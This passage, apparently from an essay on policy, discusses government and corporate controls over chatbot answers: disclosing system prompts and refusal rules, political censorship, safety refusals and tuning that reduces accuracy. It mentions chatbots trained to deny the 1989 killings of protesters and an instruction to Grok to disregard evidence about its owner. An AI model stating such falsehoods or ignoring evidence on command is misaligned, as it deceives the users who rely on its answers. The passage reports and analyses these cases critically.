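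Openness is easier to verify because a developer can publish its system prompt, its rules for refusals and the changes it made to satisfy a government. Users then know which answers to distrust, and outsiders can test whether the rules do what the company claims. The American order partly supports this by allowing partisan judgments that users can readily see, and agencies may ask vendors to disclose their prompts and filters. GSA's plan for secret benchmarks worked against openness. But disclosure doesn't make a false answer accurate. A chatbot that disclosed its loyalty to the Party would still be wrong if it denied that soldiers killed protesters in 1989.

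The effects on accuracy and honesty depend mostly on how the controls treat true statements. Safety training also suppresses some true statements, such as working instructions for a weapon, but it usually does so through refusals, and the facts it withholds are useful mainly for causing harm. Political controls can withhold facts that citizens need to judge their rulers, or replace them with falsehoods. Tuning with a benign purpose can also reduce accuracy, as when Google's diversity tuning produced inaccurate pictures of history. Government controls aren't always worse. In its final clause, GSA asks vendors for reasonable efforts at accuracy, whereas Grok's February instruction was to disregard evidence about its owner.
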